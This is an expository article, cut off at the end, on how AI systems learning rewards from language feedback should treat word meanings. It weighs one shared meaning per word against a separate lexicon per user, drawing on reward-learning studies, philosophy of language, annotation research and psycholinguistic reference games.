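# Personal and shared word meanings in learning rewards from language feedback

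## How spoken or written feedback becomes a reward

In language-based reward learning, a system infers what a person wants, expressed as a numerical reward, from what that person says about the system's behaviour. When someone tells a cleaning robot to stay out of the kitchen, or asks a writing assistant for a more formal letter, the system changes the scores it uses to choose what to do next. For this to work, the system has to link each word to what the speaker meant by it. Because people use words differently, a system can process every sentence without a technical fault and still learn a goal that nobody intended.

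### Rewards, features and reward models

A reward function assigns a number to each action a system might take in each situation, with higher numbers for behaviour the person prefers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it as $r(s,a)$, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. For a chatbot, $s$ is the prompt and $a$ the reply. Nobody can write down the full function for "a good reply", so developers train a second model to approximate it. This reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, and the developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reward models proxy objectives. The chatbot learns from the scores, not directly from people, so it inherits any errors in the scores.

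The usual raw material is comparisons. A person looks at two replies and picks one. In the standard account that Zeng and colleagues set out, the person perceives each reply's reward plus a random error, and the chance of preferring $a$ to $a'$ is

$$P(a \succ a') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(a'))}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Any choice the rewards cannot explain goes into the error term, whatever its real cause.

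A comparison shows which reply a person preferred, but not why. The person can explain why in words by naming features. A feature is a property of behaviour that a program can check or measure, such as whether the robot is in the kitchen, or whether a letter contains a contraction or exceeds 300 words. The simplest reward built on features is a weighted sum, with positive weights for features the person likes and negative weights for those they dislike. Learning from language then means adjusting these weights after each sentence of feedback.

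### From a chat message to a changed weight

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built an early system that covers every step from feedback to reward and is simple enough to work through by hand. They began with a two-player game. The learner steered a robot around a screen and collected coloured shapes without knowing their values. The teacher could see the values, which ranged from −10 to 10, and typed free-form feedback after each eight-second round. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was. After 104 pairs had played ten rounds each, Sumers and colleagues wrote programs to play the learner's role.

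One teacher wrote that the light-blue squares were "high valued". The program uses an off-the-shelf tool to score the sentiment of each message on a scale from −30 to 30, and this one scores +13. A classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled messages then sorts the feedback by type, which determines what the sentiment applies to. Praise or criticism ("good job") applies to the features of whatever the robot has just collected. A command after the fact ("top left would have been better") applies to the objects in that corner. A description applies to the features it names, in this case blue squares.

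The last step is a regression:

$$\zeta = f^{\top}w + \varepsilon$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sentiment, $f$ marks the features the message is about, $w$ contains the teacher's weights, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for each weight, with a standard deviation of 5. With the error variance of ½ that Sumers and colleagues chose, the single message about blue squares moves the estimate for that feature to $25 \times 13 / 25.5$, or about 12.7, and reduces the standard deviation from 5 to about 0.7. In the next round, the robot chooses the objects that score highest under its updated estimates.

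A word's meaning matters at the step that fills in $f$. For this step, Sumers and colleagues wrote their own word lists, which mapped "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet" to the same feature. A word's grounding is the link a learner makes between the word and the features it picks out. A misgrounded term is a word in feedback that the learner links to features other than those the speaker meant. Even if the learner gets the sentiment and the arithmetic right, it then assigns the weight to the wrong feature, with the same near-certainty as in the case of the blue squares.

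Sumers and colleagues limited this danger in their game by choosing colours and shapes that are easy to name. They also assigned each teacher's preferences themselves, so they always knew the right answer, which nobody does for a real user. Praise and criticism don't depend on the word lists, and they appeared in 63% of rounds in the human games, compared with 34% for descriptions and 6% for commands after the fact. But teachers relied more on descriptions early, when the learner had learned least, and moved to praise and criticism as its play improved, so word meaning matters most at the start.

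In a live test, three programs learned from 148 new teachers. The "literal" one worked as above. The "pragmatic" one added two assumptions about how people talk: a bare mention such as "pink circles" counts as approval, and features the teacher doesn't mention lose value. The third was a small neural network with no word list, trained on the recorded games to predict weights directly from a message and the robot's behaviour. The score was the percentage of the best possible result, averaged over ten rounds. The pragmatic program reached 42.8, the network 35.0 and the literal program 34.7. Human learners had reached 44.3, but they had the help of a running score, which the programs did not have.

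Another result is more relevant to personal meanings. When Sumers and colleagues drew feedback from many teachers instead of one, all three programs did better, and the network improved most. They suggest that the network "may be vulnerable to idiosyncratic communication styles". But feedback from many teachers also carries more varied information, so the comparison is only weak evidence that learning from a single speaker causes the problem.

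### Typed corrections to a robot arm

Language models have since replaced the hand-made lists. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler and colleagues, October 2026) presents FLEX, a system that changes a robot's reward after a user types a correction. It uses language to choose which features matter and demonstrations of the task to set how much weight each one gets.

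After each correction, a language model can edit the robot's list of features in three ways: adding one that is missing, generalising one that is too narrow, and masking one that is irrelevant. Suppose a robot in a simulated kitchen tracks its distance from the goal and from the fridge, and the user types "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The language model should add the distance from the stove, generalise it to cover all heat sources, and mask the distance from the fridge. It then writes a short program that computes the new feature from the positions of objects. The part of the system that learns the reward receives only the numbers from that program, not the user's sentence.

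In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX earned between 0.91 and 1.00 of the attainable reward, while each of three rival methods dropped to 0.64 or lower in at least one. Lee and colleagues also tested the edits separately over 105 trials and found error rates of 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. They then asked 12 people to make five consecutive corrections per task to a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. Participants rated FLEX above the two rivals they tried on how well it understood their intent. When the team later combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

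However, the experimenters chose that intended reward for the participants. Everyone who did the coffee task had the same preset goal, to keep the cup away from electronics, and saw the correct path next to the robot's. The study therefore tests whether FLEX can decode a sentence with a known purpose, but can't show what happens when two people type the same sentence for different purposes.

FLEX takes its word meanings from the language model's general knowledge, and the prompt for adding a feature instructs the model to choose the single most likely object if several explanations fit. That is sensible for "electronics", but Lee and colleagues report that the reliance on common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. Suppose a user asks the arm to avoid fragile things, meaning a cracked wooden bowl. The scene description lists the bowl as wooden, lightweight, round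 and dishware, and FLEX may generalise only to properties on that list, so "fragile" is a misgrounded term. Demonstrations could push a superfluous feature's weight towards zero, but they cannot give weight to a missing feature.

Other designs also give a word one meaning for all speakers, though at different stages. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) uses no reward. Its system lets spoken-style corrections alter a robot's controls, and it matches each new phrase to the nearest phrase in the training data. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a frozen text encoder turns each stated reason into a list of numbers that is the same for anyone who uses that wording. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives people more freedom by letting them name their own standards of quality, but a single reward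 model interprets the names, so two people who both type "gentle" get the same standard.

Methods also differ in how much of the feedback's wording they keep. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges them on a scale from training on the full critique to reducing it to one number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) stays closer to the text. Its reward model writes critiques and is rewarded when their main arguments match those in human critiques. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is near the other end. It sorts chatbot users' follow-up messages into grades of satisfaction and trains one reward model for all users on about 186,000 of the results. A complaint that a reply is "too informal" becomes a low grade, and the model has to infer what was wrong with the reply from thousands of other grades. When a language model scores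 text against a written rubric, the wording is kept, but the model must pick one reading of contested terms such as "objectivity" before it can apply them, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out.

### Ana, Ben and the word "formal"

Ana and Ben use the same writing assistant, and both tell it to be "formal". Ana means that a letter should have no contractions, while Ben means that it should have no contractions and be longer.

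People who ask for more formal writing may reasonably want different things, such as fewer contractions or longer sentences that spell out more context. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) treats contractions as a marker of informal, conversational style, in line with dictionary advice. For *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* (2016), Pavlick and Tetreault asked people to make informal sentences from a question-and-answer site more formal. In a sample of 100 rewrites, 16% spelled out contractions and 16% added context that the original had left unsaid. Longer sentences also tended to get higher formality ratings, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.53 depending on the type of text. Pavlick and Tetreault found no agreed definition of formality and assumed that each person has their own. For *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (2011), Lahiri and Lu gave two raters 500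 sentences and no definition. One rater called a large number of them formal and the other called almost as many informal, even though the two broadly agreed on which sentences were more formal than others.

Now give the assistant the regression from the shapes game, with two features, and let each request for formality count as a sentiment of +15. If "formal" has Ana's meaning, all of that sentiment goes to the first feature. If it has Ben's, the method divides $f$ equally between the two. From the same starting beliefs, one request produces these weights:

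| Meaning the assistant uses for "formal" | Weight on "no contractions" | Weight on "greater length" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 14.7 | 0 |
| Ben's | 14.4 | 14.4 |

If an assistant uses Ben's meaning for both users, it will pad Ana's letters and value the padding as highly as removing contractions, the one change she asked for. If it uses Ana's meaning for both, it will leave Ben's letters too short. Either way, it removes the contractions, as both users wanted, so the mistake is easy to miss. Ana and Ben have a hidden difference in meaning because they use the same word by different standards and neither notices.

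### Meaning, preference and noise

Suppose Ana rejects a long letter of a kind that Ben has approved. The cause could lie in any of three parts of the regression. If she and Ben mean different things by "formal", the difference is in $f$, the features that the word picks out. If they agree that formal letters are long and free of contractions, but Ana wants short letters, the difference is one of preference and belongs in the weights $w$. If Ana skimmed the letter and pressed the wrong button, her rejection is noise and belongs in $\varepsilon$.

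People can disagree sharply about what they prefer even when each of them is consistent. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers who compared pairs of stories agreed little, yet six of the seven followed a steady priority, with some putting clear narrative first and others emotional immediacy. Some annotators are less consistent than others, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that they differ only by degree, so there is no separate group of bad annotators for a developer to remove.

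Treating feedback as noise is also a judgement, and it can have large effects. Chatbot users sometimes complain when the system rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues treat such complaints as noise and correct the labels. The correction changed only about 572 labels, but when they left it out, their smaller model's accuracy on tests where refusal is the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. An annoyed user may still be sincere, in which case the correction removes a preference that the developers have decided not to serve. *NUTMEG* (2025) treats disagreement among annotators more carefully, estimating a separate correct answer for each subgroup while discounting careless work. This keeps real disagreement in the data but doesn't show whether the subgroups differ in what they mean or in what they want.

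If Ana dislikes length, the assistant should keep everything short. But if she only means something narrower by "formal", she may welcome a long letter when she asks for a "detailed" one, and an assistant that has recorded her rejection as a dislike of length will shorten that letter too. Whether a learner can tell the two cases apart is a hard question, because the sentiment in the regression depends only on the product of $f$ and $w$.

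The assistant's designer has to decide what it should store as the meaning of "formal". It could keep one meaning for everyone and refine it with corrections from Ana, Ben and all other users. It could keep a separate lexicon for each user, which is that person's full set of links between words and meanings. This is similar to how conversation partners form conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements to see and name a thing in a certain way. Or it could start everyone with a shared meaning and adjust it for each user as their feedback comes in, so that Ben's first request gets the common reading of "formal" and his twentieth gets one closer to his own.

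## The case for one shared meaning per word

When Ana asks a colleague for a formal letter, she expects the colleague to understand "formal" roughly as other English speakers would. People who favour one shared meaning per word likewise want an assistant to learn what "formal" means in the wider community and use that meaning for every user. If Ana wants something narrower, she can ask for a letter that is "formal but short", and the assistant can record her dislike of length as a preference.

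### Why speakers keep to common meanings

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis explained why people keep to common meanings although nobody forces them to. He started from coordination problems, in which people care much more about making choices that fit together than about which fitting combination they choose. One of his examples came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy line, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. The reverse rule would have worked equally well, but once most people followed the existing one, nobody gained by breaking it.

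Lewis defines a convention, roughly, as a regularity in a population's behaviour that almost everyone conforms to, expects the others to conform to, and wants to conform to as long as the others do. Some other regularity must also have been able to do the same job. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Word meanings fit the definition well, because nothing in the sound of "formal" ties it to contractions.

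The benefit grows as more people join in. Suppose a share $q$ of a population uses "formal" in Ana's sense and everyone else uses it in Ben's. Two strangers who meet at random use the word in the same sense with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

That is 50% when the population splits evenly, 68% when $q$ is 0.8 and about 90% when $q$ is 0.95. An assistant that silently adapts to each user could weaken the pressure that keeps this figure high, because Ana would never find out that her colleagues understand the word differently.

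However, Lewis set no minimum size for a population. Another of his examples is two people rowing a boat, who have to keep in time. Ana and her assistant could also count as a population of two, with their own convention for "formal". Lewis's account therefore explains why the two of them need a common meaning, but a further argument is needed to show that they must use the same meaning as everyone else.

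### Elms, arthritis and gluten

Hilary Putnam gave one argument for shared meanings in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same idea of both trees. Yet when he said "elm", he meant elms, because he relied on other people in his community who could tell the two apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. A few speakers know how to identify gold or elms, and everyone else relies on their knowledge when using the words. If an assistant learned "elm" only from Putnam's own usage, it would learn a word that covers both trees, and it might order him the wrong one.

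Tyler Burge went further in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He described a patient who has had arthritis for years and holds many true beliefs about it, such as that it makes his wrists and fingers ache. The patient tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

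Burge then imagined a second community in which people use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in the patient's thigh. The patient's body and experiences are exactly the same there, but what he tells his doctor is true. Burge therefore concluded that what the patient says and thinks depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

The real patient goes on to accept that he was wrong about arthritis, and doesn't protest that he meant something else. Burge used this to answer the objection that the patient has a private concept, which covers thighs, and spoke truly in his own sense. The patient's reaction makes sense only if he was trying to use the doctor's word all along.

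Suppose a user asks a recipe assistant for gluten-free dinners and keeps approving dishes made with spelt, a kind of wheat that contains gluten. A learner that builds a private lexicon will conclude that "gluten-free" permits spelt for this user. But if the user is cooking for a guest with coeliac disease, they don't want spelt in the meal. They have made a factual mistake, which the assistant should correct rather than learn.

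This argument works only when there is somebody to defer to. Doctors can settle what arthritis is, and a food laboratory can measure gluten, but nobody has comparable authority over "formal", for which Pavlick and Tetreault found no agreed definition. If the assistant told Ana that formal letters are long, she could reasonably answer that hers aren't. Putnam's and Burge's cases therefore support a shared meaning strongly for technical words and much more weakly for words of style.

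### Arguing over "fair"

People often refuse to defer to anyone about the meaning of words such as "fair". In "Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms" (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that two people can really disagree even if they mean different things by such a word. Philosophers had often reasoned that those two people would just be talking past each other. One of Plunkett and Sundell's examples is an argument over whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was a great athlete. Both sides know how fast the horse ran. If one side uses "athlete" for animals as well as people and the other only for people, each may be speaking truly in its own sense. They still disagree about who should get the recognition that goes with the word, and that matters to them. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, in which each speaker uses the word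 to press for a particular way of using it.

Suppose two nurses, Carla and Dev, share an assistant that draws up the ward's rota, and both ask for a fair one. Carla means that everyone works the same number of night shifts, while Dev means that people with small children work fewer. If the assistant keeps a separate meaning of "fair" for each nurse, then when they ask about different weeks, it can tell both that its work matches their idea of fairness, and neither learns that they disagree. But the ward has only one rota, so one nurse's idea of fairness will be overruled without the two ever having discussed it.

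The example is a good reason to keep such disputes in the open, but a weaker reason to give "fair" one fixed definition. Under Plunkett and Sundell's own theory, the two speakers can mean different things, and a designer who defines "fair" as equal nights has also ended the argument, in Carla's favour. An assistant could record both senses and tell the nurses that they use the word differently. It would also have to find out whether they disagree about the word or about the rota. People can sometimes test this by restating their views without the word.

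### One definition for every rater

Developers faced a similar choice when they paid people to label data. "Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" (2022), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, calls the two options descriptive and prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters use their own judgement and the data record how their views differ. In prescriptive labelling, the developer writes one standard and asks every rater to apply it, even if they disagree with it.

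Röttger and colleagues gave three groups of 20 people the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not. One group went by personal feeling, one received only a short definition of hate speech, and one followed detailed guidelines. Agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.20 for the group that went by feeling and 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines. The group with only the definition agreed about as little as the group that went by feeling.

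So the detailed guidelines produced the agreement, and a definition of a sentence or two added almost none. High agreement means only that the raters applied the guidelines the same way, and whoever wrote the guidelines had already decided whose sense of "hateful" would enter the data. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend the prescriptive approach when a developer wants a model to apply one view consistently, and the descriptive approach when the aim is to learn what different people think.

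### The documents that guide Claude and GPT

AI laboratories now write guidelines for models as well as for raters. They publish long documents about how a model should behave and train the model to follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, gives some everyday words special meanings. For example, it uses "broadly safe" to mean not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, which is far from what a user means by a safe ladder.

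Askell and Carlsmith rely on common usage for ethical words that they leave undefined. They want such a word to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context", and they don't want Claude to delay its decisions until it has settled the definition. In ordinary practice, as they describe it, people use words like "goodness", debate what they imply and compare them with intuitions about particular cases. Arguments like the one between Carla and Dev are part of the practice that Claude should draw on.

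The passage is about the words in Anthropic's own text and does not allow Claude to override what a user means by "formal". For users' requests, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to find the most plausible interpretation, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from.

The definitions section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers roles and technical terms, such as "assistant", "developer", "user", "tool" and "token", but has no entry for words like "harm" or "fair". The roles need exact definitions because the Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the version of 29 October 2026 is organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five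 core values*, reported that the new text also drops most of the style rules and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". When a laboratory changes a defined term in a public document, everyone can see the change and it applies to everyone at once.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI separates defaults for tone and style, which a model may adjust from context, from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which only an explicit instruction can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the same division between weak and firm defaults in the October version. These rules cover behaviour rather than word meaning, but a designer might apply the same division to words. An assistant could learn what Ben means by "formal" from the letters he approves, but adopt his sense of "objective" only if he explicitly asked it to.

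### More data, a starting point and public checks

With one meaning per word, a system can learn from everybody's corrections. If each correction estimates the meaning of "formal" with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent corrections has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Five corrections from Ana reduce it to about $0.45\sigma$, while 10,000 corrections from all users reduce it to $0.01\sigma$. The average helps Ana only if her own meaning is close to it, and other people's feedback can't show where she differs. But if she uses a word only twice a year, she will probably never make enough corrections for the system to learn her own meaning accurately.

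The system also needs a starting meaning for words before a new user has corrected anything. Word meaning mattered most at this stage in the game that Sumers and colleagues built. OpenAI calls its defaults the model's "best guess" for users who haven't stated a preference, and says it has them for predictability. With defaults, people can anticipate what the model will do without first writing full instructions.

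Shared meanings also help outsiders check a model's behavior. If "harmful" meant something different for each user, an auditor who found a reply that seemed harmful could not tell whether the model had broken a rule. OpenAI argues that publishing the behavior it intends helps people tell whether what a model does is deliberate or a mistake. It has also released a set of test scenarios, partly to check whether models interpret the Spec as intended.

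Private meanings would also make rules easier to evade. A user who taught an assistant that "weapon" excludes nerve agents would have removed part of a ban without changing its text. Askell and Carlsmith list resistance to manipulation as an advantage of clear rules, and that resistance requires that users can't redefine the words. Under the 2025 Spec, ChatGPT's personalisation should never override any principle above the lowest level of authority. Mowshowitz reports that the group of principles containing this commitment is unchanged in the new version.

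Even a well-meant private lexicon can be hard for its user to inspect. The October 2026 Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because it replaces the person's judgement with its own. An assistant that infers Ana's meaning of "formal" and never shows it to her comes slightly closer to doing this. A designer could avoid the problem by letting her read and edit the entry, so the warning applies more to hidden meanings than to personal ones.

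### When models read the same rule differently

The main objection is that the same text can be interpreted in different ways. For example, a laboratory can give every model the same sentence about harm and still get different verdicts on the same reply.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as rules for a chatbot's replies. Five openly available language models then judged whether replies in 1,000 real conversations met each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, they were not unanimous in more than 85%. One requires a reply to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate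 a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

A panel of five judges is easily split. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time, half of all panels would be split. A split rate of 85% is much closer to chance, since five coin tosses would give a mixed result 94% of the time. Part of the difficulty may be that such broad rules don't obviously apply to most conversations. For example, it is hard to say whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

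Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, asked separately whether a principle applied and what followed from it. The principles came from language models rather than a laboratory's document. The models had looked through records of people choosing between two chatbot replies and proposed principles that might explain the choices. Six models then applied a sample of these principles to pairs of replies. Clifford and colleagues also ran the same model several times to see how much of the disagreement was just inconsistency.

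| Agreement on | Different models | One model, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the principle applies | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Which reply it favours, if it applies | 72.2% | 80.5% |

Different models disagreed about the favoured reply in 27.8% of cases, but a single model disagreed with itself in 19.5%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves about 8 percentage points, or three-tenths of the total, for differences between models. These differences are more troublesome than random inconsistency, which tends to average out over thousands of training labels, because a model's habitual reading of a word affects the reward every time. A developer who replaces one judge model with another may therefore change what the chatbot learns, even if the principles stay the same.

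Clifford and colleagues also found that a plain list of principles doesn't specify which should take priority when they conflict, as principles favouring brevity and completeness often will. They compared two ways of picking a reply: having a language model read the whole list and choose, and taking a simple majority vote over the separate principles. The two methods picked the same reply only 73.4% of the time.

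Both studies used models weaker than current ones, so the percentages may be different today. But human raters have the same problem, and in Röttger's experiment they barely agreed when they had only a short definition.

### Worked cases, rules of reading and narrower wording

Defenders of a shared meaning can answer that personal meanings have the same problem. If Ana's assistant stores a note that "formal" means "no contractions, but keep it natural", a model still has to interpret "natural". With a shared text, researchers can at least give the same sentence to several models and count the disagreements, as He and colleagues did. Nobody could do that as thoroughly for millions of private notes, each based on a handful of examples.

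They can also add worked cases. Courts do this through precedent, and Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that the meaning of a legal rule becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied facts and deal with its ambiguities one by one. OpenAI includes short examples in the Spec for the same purpose, usually with one reply that complies and one that doesn't. One of them tells a reader much more about being non-judgemental than the word itself does. In it, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply helps with the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

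Examples help only if they fall near the boundary. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec, so they teach little about difficult cases. Caputo acknowledges that past cases sometimes support more than one rule equally well, and a judge then has to choose a rule on grounds such as justice or policy.

Another remedy is to state how readers should interpret the rules. He and colleagues borrowed 12 strategies from the way American courts read statutes. One tells the reader to stay close to the literal text, and another to look to the rule's broader purpose. They gave all five judge models the same strategy, tried each strategy in turn on the five most disputed rules, and measured disagreement by entropy:

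$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of the panel that gave verdict $y$. For a yes-or-no question, $D$ is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. Across 5,000 conversations, average disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy. Most strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

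A stated method for combining principles can also be almost as accurate as letting a language model weigh them. After Clifford and colleagues filtered and rewrote their principles, the majority vote matched people's choices 64.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the language model that weighed the list in its own way. Anyone can recompute a majority vote, but a model's unexplained overall judgement is much harder to reproduce.

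Narrower wording produced the largest gains in agreement. He and colleagues had a language model revise five disputed rules until the verdicts converged. Average entropy for "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the rule became one about prioritising actions that reduce global risks and harm. For a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, it fell from 0.265 to 0.027 once the rule required only that replies not "promote or condone" these practices. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But at least some of the agreement probably comes from asking for less, since a cake recipe satisfies the new rule on torture but not the old one.

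These figures also come from a single judge model that followed each of the 12 strategies in turn, not from the panel of five. When Clifford and colleagues tested rewritten principles across six different models, agreement on the favoured reply rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. They attribute most of that fall to the weakest of the six, which seems to have had trouble with the more complex wording.

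## The case for a separate meaning for each user

People who favour a separate meaning for each user want an assistant to learn words the way two colleagues do in conversation. Unlike readers of a public rule, colleagues can ask each other what they mean, and they often end up with names that would puzzle a stranger. Ana's assistant would learn "formal" only from Ana's letters and corrections, and Ben's only from Ben's. The main support for this view comes from studies in which psychologists recorded pairs of people settling on words together.

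### Twelve shapes without names

Most of these experiments use a repeated reference game, which Robert Krauss and his colleagues devised in the 1960s. In the version that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) describe in *Referring as a collaborative process*, two students sit at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both have the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a figure made of simple geometric pieces that looks vaguely like a person or an animal. One student, the director, has the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, has them in a random order and must rearrange them to match. They can talk as much as they like, and they play six rounds with the same figures in new orders.

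The figures have no ordinary names, so each pair has to invent some. In the first round, one director in this experiment described a figure as looking like someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot far above the other. The matcher asked about a diamond on the right side and the director confirmed it, for a total of 54 words. In the third round the director called the same figure "the person climbing the stairs", and the exchange took 11 words. In the sixth it was "stair climber", and the exchange took four words. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) retell this example in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*. They later recorded 32 more pairs, whose average time per round fell from 340 seconds at the start to 49 seconds by the sixth round.

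Psychologists call this tendency to settle on the same words for the same things "lexical entrainment". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs see it as joint work, in which the speaker presents a description and the listener accepts it, corrects it or adds to it. They go on until both believe the listener has understood well enough. The description then becomes part of their common ground, what the partners take each other to know and accept. The director can say "stair climber" in the sixth round only because the matcher remembers the feet and the diamond from the first round.

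Listeners often accept a description by letting the conversation continue. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who does this may have misunderstood without realising it. In the game, a misplaced card soon exposes the mistake. If Ana sends a letter without comment, her assistant may also count that as acceptance, but nobody checks whether it understood her request for the right reasons.

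### "Shoe" and "pennyloafer"

In "Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation" (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested whether people agree on what to call things or just use the shortest description that works. They used pictures of everyday objects, which already have names. People in two different conversations had only about a 10% chance of using the same term for the same object, but partners within a conversation were much more consistent.

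When the cards included only one shoe, directors usually called it "the shoe". Brennan and Clark then added other kinds of shoe, so directors had to be more specific and say "the pennyloafer". When they took the other shoes away, directors often kept saying "the pennyloafer", though a speaker who cared only about being informative would have gone back to "the shoe".

Another possible explanation is that "pennyloafer" was fresh in the directors' minds. In a second experiment, directors who had used the detailed term more often were indeed more likely to keep it. The third experiment separated memory for a word from agreement with a partner. Some directors finished the game with the same matcher and others with a newcomer. Both groups had used "pennyloafer" before, but those with a newcomer were less likely to keep it and more likely to go back to "shoe".

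Brennan and Clark concluded that the original partners had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object as a pennyloafer, which didn't include the newcomer. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, consider the continued use of "pennyloafer" weak evidence for this, because people often give more detail than they need. That is a fair objection to the first experiment, but it doesn't explain why directors dropped the extra detail with a new partner, who would have had more use for it.

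Recency also fails to explain what happens when an old partner comes back. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes a study by Stellmann and Brennan in which speakers spent four rounds with one partner, four with another and then returned to the first. Speakers smoothly resumed the way of seeing a figure that they had agreed on with their first partner. If they had simply repeated their latest term, a speaker who had called a figure "the anchor" throughout the four rounds with the second partner should have kept calling it that with the first.

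Seeing the old partner may have jogged the speaker's memory, without any reasoning about what that partner knew. The difference between these explanations matters a lot to psychologists, but either one gives an assistant's designer a reason to store words together with the person who used them.

### What speakers do with a new partner

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark studied how much a second partner has to know before a speaker will use the short names. Each director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with a second matcher, who had spent the first six rounds in one of four places. The table compares the director's last round with the first matcher and first round with the second.

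| Where the second matcher spent the first six rounds | Words per figure, old partner | Words per figure, new partner | Time for first round with new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent participant | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 s |
| In the next room, seeing and hearing everything on a monitor | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 s |
| In the same room, hearing the talk but unable to see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 s |
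| In another room, doing an unrelated task | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 s |

Directors used nearly four times as many words as before when their partner had missed everything. Overhearing the names without seeing the figures didn't help at all, because a name like "stair climber" is useless to someone who has never seen which shape it refers to.

The matchers who watched on a monitor had the same information as those who sat beside the director, and the directors knew this. Yet the monitor matchers' first round took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark argue that people are more confident about what they share with someone who took part in the conversation, even silently. They tested only eight groups in each condition, and the monitor groups came from a different university. The difference in time between these two conditions was clear, but the difference in the number of words fell just short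 of statistical significance.

An assistant that has read Ana's old emails is in a similar position to the matchers at the monitor. It may have all the information it needs to work out what she means by "formal", but Ana can't be sure it has done so, so she may still spell out what she wants.

The directors kept some of their speed when they changed partners. In the group whose second matcher was new to the figures, the first round took 304 seconds with the first matcher and 196 with the second. The improvement probably came from the directors' practice at describing the figures. An assistant that starts from nothing with each user would lose that kind of benefit.

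### When an old partner changes the name

Listeners also keep track of who used a name, as Metzing and Brennan (2003) showed in *When conceptual pacts are broken*. In their experiment, a speaker who worked with the researchers repeatedly used one name for an unusual object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a different one asked the listener to find the object, using either the old name or a new name, "the silver pipe". The researchers tracked the listener's eyes.

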